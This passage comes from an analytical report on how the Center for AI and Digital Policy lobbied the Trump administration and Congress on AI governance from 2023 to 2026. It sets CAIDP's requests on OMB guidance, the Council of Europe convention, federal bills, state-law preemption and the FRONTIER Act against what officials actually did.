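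Most of the cuts make the text stricter, in line with CAIDP's usual dislike of qualifiers, but omitting "others" weakens it. An agency's "users" are mainly the staff who operate a system, and its "subject matter experts" are specialists, so only "others" could have covered a person whose benefits claim the system had rejected. The Universal Guidelines give that person a right to know the basis of the decision, so on this point CAIDP asked Trump for less than its own standard and less than his order allowed.

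CAIDP also changed the scope of the wording it borrowed. Each principle in section 3 instructs federal agencies, but CAIDP left out the agencies and wrote about AI systems in general. That could include systems in private use, which Trump had never agreed to cover.

Other groups used the same approach. In March 2025 CAIDP joined a coalition letter asking OMB to keep detailed public inventories of agencies' AI systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' list of signatories. The Federation's *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025) argues that Trump's first administration saw transparency and public trust as a way to promote AI. It quotes his instruction that agencies use AI in a way that "fosters public trust and confidence", and attributes it to a 2019 order, but the instruction comes from Executive Order 13960.

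The ACLU (2025) led a separate coalition whose letter quoted the same instruction. According to EPIC, which signed the letter, the coalition asked OMB to preserve both the inventories and the minimum practices, partly because two statutes supported them. The letter is not evidence of Rotenberg's views.

This tactic gives a Republican source to officials who may agree with a safeguard but cannot be seen to defend Biden's policy. It also relies on an order still in force, Trump's Executive Order 13960, because Trump revoked Biden's order but not his own. In its April 2025 memo on agencies' use of AI, the Office of Management and Budget described its requirements as consistent with Executive Order 13960 and the AI in Government Act.

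But a president can depart from an earlier order at any time, and nobody outside the government can enforce one in court. Old wording about agencies also gives little support for new duties on companies. At most, the tactic could be expected to protect existing rules for agencies from repeal, which is roughly what happened. How much CAIDP contributed to that outcome is uncertain, since OMB had a statutory duty to issue guidance and several coalitions made the same arguments to it.

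### What the administration did

According to AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*, OMB replaced both Biden-era memos in April 2025. The new memo on use merged the safety and rights categories into one, "high-impact AI", and kept a list of minimum practices, including testing, impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a route for appeals. It dropped the separate duties to look for algorithmic discrimination and to offer an opt-out. Agencies must still have a plan to discontinue a high-impact system that performs badly.

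OMB changed more in the memo on purchasing. The Software Improvement Group, a software consultancy, reports that the new guidance rescinded some of Biden's safeguards, put more weight on speed and favoured American-made AI, while still requiring privacy protections. In July 2025 Trump issued an order against what the White House called "woke" AI in government. He used federal purchasing to influence how companies build models, as Hickok had recommended, but for a purpose CAIDP had not proposed.

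The table sets CAIDP's main requests against the record up to late 2026.

| CAIDP's request, 2025 | What the administration did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fully fund the AI Safety Institute | Renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and narrowed its focus towards national security | The body survived with a different mission |
| Carry forward the OMB memo on buying AI | Replaced it in April 2025 | Refused, though some privacy terms remain |
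| Ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention | Withdrew from engagement with it, according to Rotenberg in May 2026 | Refused |
| Keep rights-violating AI out of government and the private sector | Kept minimum practices for agencies' high-impact AI and set no general equivalent for companies | Partly met for agencies |

The most ambitious of these requests concerned the convention. By May 2025 it had 41 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada, according to *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* by Yoder and Randolph (2025) of CAIDP. Parties must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and provide remedies when they do not. These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a government must address the risks but may choose how. The convention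 exempts national security.

CAIDP called the convention "US-sponsored", which overstates the US role. The United States is not a member of the Council of Europe, but it took part in the negotiations as an observer. To ratify the convention, Trump would normally need the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Ratification would have strengthened the case for a federal statute, because the country would have had to report to other governments on how it was protecting people. But ratification would probably not have given an American job applicant anything to use in court until Congress had also legislated.

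The White House published its Action Plan on July 23, 2025, with more than 90 proposed actions. Much of it was deregulatory. Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, a law firm's summary, says the plan would direct federal AI funding away from states with overly restrictive rules and have OSTP look for federal regulations that hinder innovation. But the plan also assigned the renamed institute to evaluate advanced models for national security risks, which corresponded to CAIDP's request for stronger safety standards.

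CAIDP had told commenters that they were entitled to a "reasoned response" and should "evaluate the outcome". That was optimistic, because agencies owe such a response when they make regulations, but OSTP was only gathering ideas for a plan. OSTP received more than 10,000 comments. CAIDP's list of statements, which runs to October 2025, contains no evaluation of the plan.

### The 2026 order on advanced models

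On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which covers the same subject as Biden's reporting rule. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified testing process to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

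Biden's order required developers to report information and test results. Under Trump's order, the government asks for the model itself, but developers can refuse. Trump's order is also narrower, since the NSA assesses cyber capabilities and the order does not protect people subject to automated decisions. The order does not name a role for the institute that CAIDP wanted to fund, although the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, must be part of the consultations.

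People disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group that campaigns against regulation, praised the rejection of licensing but saw signs of a growing government role in choosing "trusted partners". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finished the testing framework in August but did not publish it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) which models it covered and whether companies could still share them with foreign governments.

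No CAIDP response to the order is known, but its earlier positions suggest two objections. CAIDP has repeatedly asked for public comment on federal AI policy, and the public can't comment on the framework while it is secret. In 2025 it also asked that dangerous systems not be used in the private sector, but this order lets a developer release a model whatever the government finds. The White House went further in the same direction on September 29, when it announced another order, on "super intelligence", together with the industry accord. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the announcement to praise working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

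## What has CAIDP asked Congress to do?

CAIDP has asked Congress to put binding duties on AI companies, pass a general privacy law and leave states free to regulate AI. Rotenberg signed its fullest request, a November 2024 letter to a Senate subcommittee. In the letter, CAIDP backed four bills, but only one would have placed substantial duties on companies, and all four lapsed in January 2025. Since then, CAIDP has mostly defended state AI laws against attempts in Congress to override them.

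### Promises and statutes

On July 21, 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made the first voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have outside experts help test their models before release, protect the models from theft, report the models' capabilities and limits, and develop watermarks or similar signs that AI had made a picture or recording. Eight more companies joined that September.

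No agency can enforce these commitments directly. To win a deception case over one, the FTC would have to show that the promise was definite enough to mislead people and mattered to their choices. A promise to prioritise research on social risks would probably fail that test. Even if the FTC wins, it usually gets an order about future conduct and can seek fines only if the company breaks that order. A company can also withdraw a promise openly, which leaves the FTC little to enforce.

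In a statute, Congress can set a penalty for the first violation and decide who may bring a case. The duty remains after the president who signed it leaves office, but later administrations may enforce it less vigorously. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of FTC investigations begun under Biden, to make sure they did not burden AI innovation. That December, the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose software could generate fake product reviews. Enforcement depends less on who runs the federal agencies if a statute lets state attorneys general or injured people sue.

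Rotenberg was hopeful about Congress at first. On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should consider licensing powerful models. The next day, Rotenberg published a blog post for the Association for Computing Machinery titled "A Turning Point for U.S. AI Policy". CAIDP's November 2024 letter cited that post when it called congressional action on AI "a model for bipartisan cooperation". Congress had not passed a general AI statute by then. The letter did not mention the voluntary commitments, although Senator John Hickenlooper presented them at his subcommittee's hearing as part of the answer.

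### The case for flexible standards

Hickenlooper had offered some evidence for voluntary standards a year earlier, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing published as *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He and Senator Marsha Blackburn had asked technology companies how they were using NIST's voluntary risk framework, and he said the replies showed that it was helping them build accountability, transparency and fairness into their products. NIST can also revise a framework much faster than Congress can amend a law. But the companies were describing their own conduct, so their replies are weak evidence that the framework changed it.

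At a July 2024 hearing, which the Senate Commerce Committee published as *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025), Senator Ted Cruz opposed general AI rules and said he wanted narrow laws against specific harms. He noted that the American and EU economies were about the same size in 1993 and the American one was now nearly 50 percent larger. He gave part of the credit to Washington's hands-off approach to the early internet. Cruz also objected to "supposedly optional best practices", so he was not defending flexible standards either.

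The growth comparison proves little, because the two economies differ in many ways besides technology regulation. Cruz made a stronger argument when he said that complex rules favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers. Congress can reduce that problem by exempting smaller developers.

Hany Farid, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified in November 2024, gave a good reason to doubt that voluntary measures are enough. He told senators in written answers that the largest technology companies have little incentive to build tools against fraud because "safety and defense are not profitable". He wanted AI companies held responsible for harms they knew about or should have foreseen. Farid co-founded a company that detects deepfakes, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but his argument applies to any safeguard that costs more than it brings in.

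### CAIDP's statements to Congress

The November 2024 letter lists several earlier statements. The table gives CAIDP's main request in each.

| Date | Occasion | Request |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Senate Commerce subcommittee hearing on AI transparency | Establish ways to make AI systems transparent |
| June 27, 2024 | House committee meeting on the American Privacy Rights Act | Pass federal privacy legislation |
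| July 10, 2024 | Senate Commerce hearing on privacy and AI | Protect Americans' privacy |
| September 17, 2024 | Senate Judiciary hearing with AI company insiders | Strengthen accountability for AI systems |
| November 19, 2024 | Senate Commerce subcommittee hearing on AI-enabled fraud | Press the FTC to finish its OpenAI investigation, and pass four bills |

CAIDP called these statements for the record, but the contents pages of the printed records for September 2023 and July 2024 do not list any from CAIDP. The September 2023 record includes submissions from the R Street Institute, ITIF and the Cato Institute, which are all generally sceptical of broad technology regulation. The July 2024 record includes one from the Center for AI Policy, a separate organisation with a similar name. Committees do not have to print what outsiders send them, so CAIDP may still have submitted its statements.

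The November 2024 letter appears in full in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2025). Hickenlooper added it just before closing the hearing. Rotenberg signed it with Hickok, Randolph and Janhvi Patel, a law fellow.

The broadest measure CAIDP supported in 2024 was the American Privacy Rights Act, which it urged the Senate Commerce Committee to pass. The bill would have limited the personal data companies could collect, let people see and delete their data, and replaced most general state privacy laws. Before a House committee meeting in June, the bill's House sponsors removed sections on civil rights and algorithms, the parts most relevant to automated decisions. The committee then canceled the meeting because House leaders objected. Cruz said in July that the bill gave the FTC too much power and regulated algorithms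 "under the guise of civil rights". It lapsed at the end of that Congress.

### The November 2024 letter

CAIDP first asked the senators to urge the FTC to finish investigating OpenAI and issue an order. In March 2023 it had complained to the agency that OpenAI broke consumer protection law by releasing products without enough safeguards. It warned of risks such as bad investment advice and chatbots telling children how to lie to their parents. That July, newspapers reported that the FTC was investigating the company, and CAIDP described this as the investigation it had requested. Sixteen months later, the FTC had announced no result. CAIDP gave the senators newer examples, including a ChatGPT voice that resembled Scarlett Johansson's and spam in OpenAI's chatbot store. These were reasons for public concern but did not establish that OpenAI had broken the law. CAIDP also assumed the outcome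 by asking for an order, since an investigation can end without one.

Second, CAIDP asked Congress to pass four bills in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the next Congress. It complained that committees had approved funding and resources for the industry with "little or no accountability provisions", and asked for "real accountability provisions" to protect consumers.

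| Bill | Binding duties on companies | Voluntary measures or funding | Committee that approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3312, AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Transparency reports and risk assessments for higher-risk systems, enforced by the Commerce Department | Research on how to verify the origin of online content | Senate Commerce |
| S. 4769, VET AI Act | None | A voluntary framework for independent audits | Senate Commerce |
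| S. 4178, Future of AI Innovation Act | None | A legal basis for the AI Safety Institute, and research partnerships | Senate Commerce |
| H.R. 5077, CREATE AI Act | None | Shared computing power and data for researchers | House Science, Space, and Technology |

Neither chamber passed any of the four bills before the Congress ended on January 3, 2025. CAIDP wrote that the "Senate and House Commerce Committees" had approved all four, but the House Science Committee handled H.R. 5077. The Senate Commerce Committee had approved a companion version.

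Only S. 3312 met CAIDP's demand, but it relied mainly on reports and assessments. It would not have given a rejected job applicant the right to an explanation or a human decision, which the Universal Guidelines call for. The other three bills fit CAIDP's description of the bills it complained about, and an audit framework does little to hold a company accountable if the company can decline the audit.

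CAIDP could reasonably have answered that regulators need testing methods and expert staff before they can enforce stricter rules. It made a version of this argument when it said the four bills together would support accountability "through funding and resources", although it had used almost the same phrase to describe the weakness of other bills.

Two stronger proposals came up at the same hearing, and CAIDP mentioned neither in its letter. Senator Edward Markey promoted his AI Civil Rights Act, which would make companies review their algorithms and eliminate bias. The bill was closer to the Universal Guidelines than anything on CAIDP's list. CAIDP probably left it out because it had asked for bipartisan bills, and this was a Democratic bill when Republicans were about to take over the Senate.

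The Take It Down Act, introduced by Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar, had support from both parties. It criminalized publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and required platforms to remove them on request. Trump signed it in May 2025. Congress was therefore willing to put binding duties on technology companies when the harm was specific and the victims were easy to identify. CAIDP was asking for rules that covered many uses of AI, which are harder to get through Congress.

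### The attempts to override state law

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. CAIDP joined a coalition letter led by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, which called it "irresponsible and short sighted" to restrict state legislators. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove its version, which used federal broadband money to press states to comply. The margin overstates the opposition to preemption. Cruz, who had led the push for it in the Senate, voted for removal after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed.

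Supporters next tried to put preemption in the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out in December 2025. Trump signed his order on state AI laws a few days later, on December 11. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some of the states' broadband funding. He also asked his advisers to propose a federal law that would override conflicting state rules.

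The case for a single standard has both Republican and Democratic supporters. In January 2026 a coalition of free-market groups and trade associations asked Congress to suspend certain state AI laws temporarily while it worked on a national framework. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) describes the goal as "a single, predictable standard". Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) lists two technology trade groups among the signatories, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association. Hickenlooper, a Democrat, had made a similar point at the 2024 fraud hearing, where he showed a map of state deepfake laws and called them a "patchwork" that denied industry the predictability it needed.

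In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would bar state laws about AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Mitchell (2026), in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, described it as a response to the White House's call for a federal standard.

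### "Deployed" and "developed"

In a June 18 letter, CAIDP and more than 100 other signatories urged congressional leaders to reject the draft (Demand Progress, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

The draft's supporters said states could still regulate how companies deploy AI, but not how companies develop it. The coalition replied that this distinction does not hold in practice. For example, if a state forbids a chatbot from helping users build a biological weapon, the law covers what the chatbot does after release, but the developer will comply mainly by training the model to refuse. In the coalition's words, "the only road to compliance runs straight through development". It cited safety policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and said these companies treat filters added after training as a weak final safeguard.

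Second, the coalition argued that a company could claim that almost any state AI law regulates development, and that a state attorney general with a small budget might drop a case rather than spend years litigating that question. The coalition pointed to California's AB 1064, a bill to keep certain AI systems away from children. The bill was written as a rule on deployment, but critics objected that companies would have to change how they trained their models.

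The first argument is convincing for laws about what a model may produce, but weaker for laws about how an organisation uses one. A state can require an employer to tell applicants that software screened them, or to have a person review a rejection, and the employer can comply without changing the model. A lender can stop using a model that discriminates. Much of what CAIDP wants concerns use, so a ban limited to development would threaten its notice and human review proposals less than it would threaten state safety rules. But it would threaten laws that require developers to disclose information about their models. According to the coalition, the sponsors had acknowledged that the draft would displace California's laws on AI transparency and on tracing the origin of content.

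The argument about lawsuits holds even if courts would eventually uphold most state laws. Early readers disagreed about the draft's scope. The coalition said the draft's supporters were promoting it as a way to bring state safety laws, including Illinois's new SB 315, under federal control. But the Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, reported that the draft would not override the Illinois law.

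The coalition also denied that there was a patchwork, arguing that states had passed few regulatory laws and had deliberately aligned them. It would accept a federal minimum that states could exceed. But a company operating nationally would still have to follow the strictest state's rules, so the January coalition would not get the single standard it wanted.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan revised the part of the draft on advanced models and introduced it on July 23, 2026 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious safety incidents to a new Commerce Department official. Lori Trahan's office (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day. The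 US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opted in could enforce the act. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders against a developer if a catastrophe were imminent.

The sponsors also narrowed the preemption. In *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, Trahan's office says the preemption now covers only the catastrophic risks that the federal rules address, and that states keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. The office was promoting its own bill, but the change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, still presented the bill as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork".

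The bill addresses some of the coalition's objections. In June the coalition complained that the draft would not keep a single dangerous product off the market, but the bill's emergency orders could block one in extreme cases. The daily penalties also make this a much stronger accountability bill than three of the four that CAIDP supported in 2024. But it covers only catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, so it would not help someone contest a decision about a loan or a job. CAIDP signed the June letter before the sponsors made these changes, so its signature is not evidence that it opposes the FRONTIER Act.

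Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. If Congress does not pass it by January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers after the midterms, whose results Smith (2026) discusses in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*.
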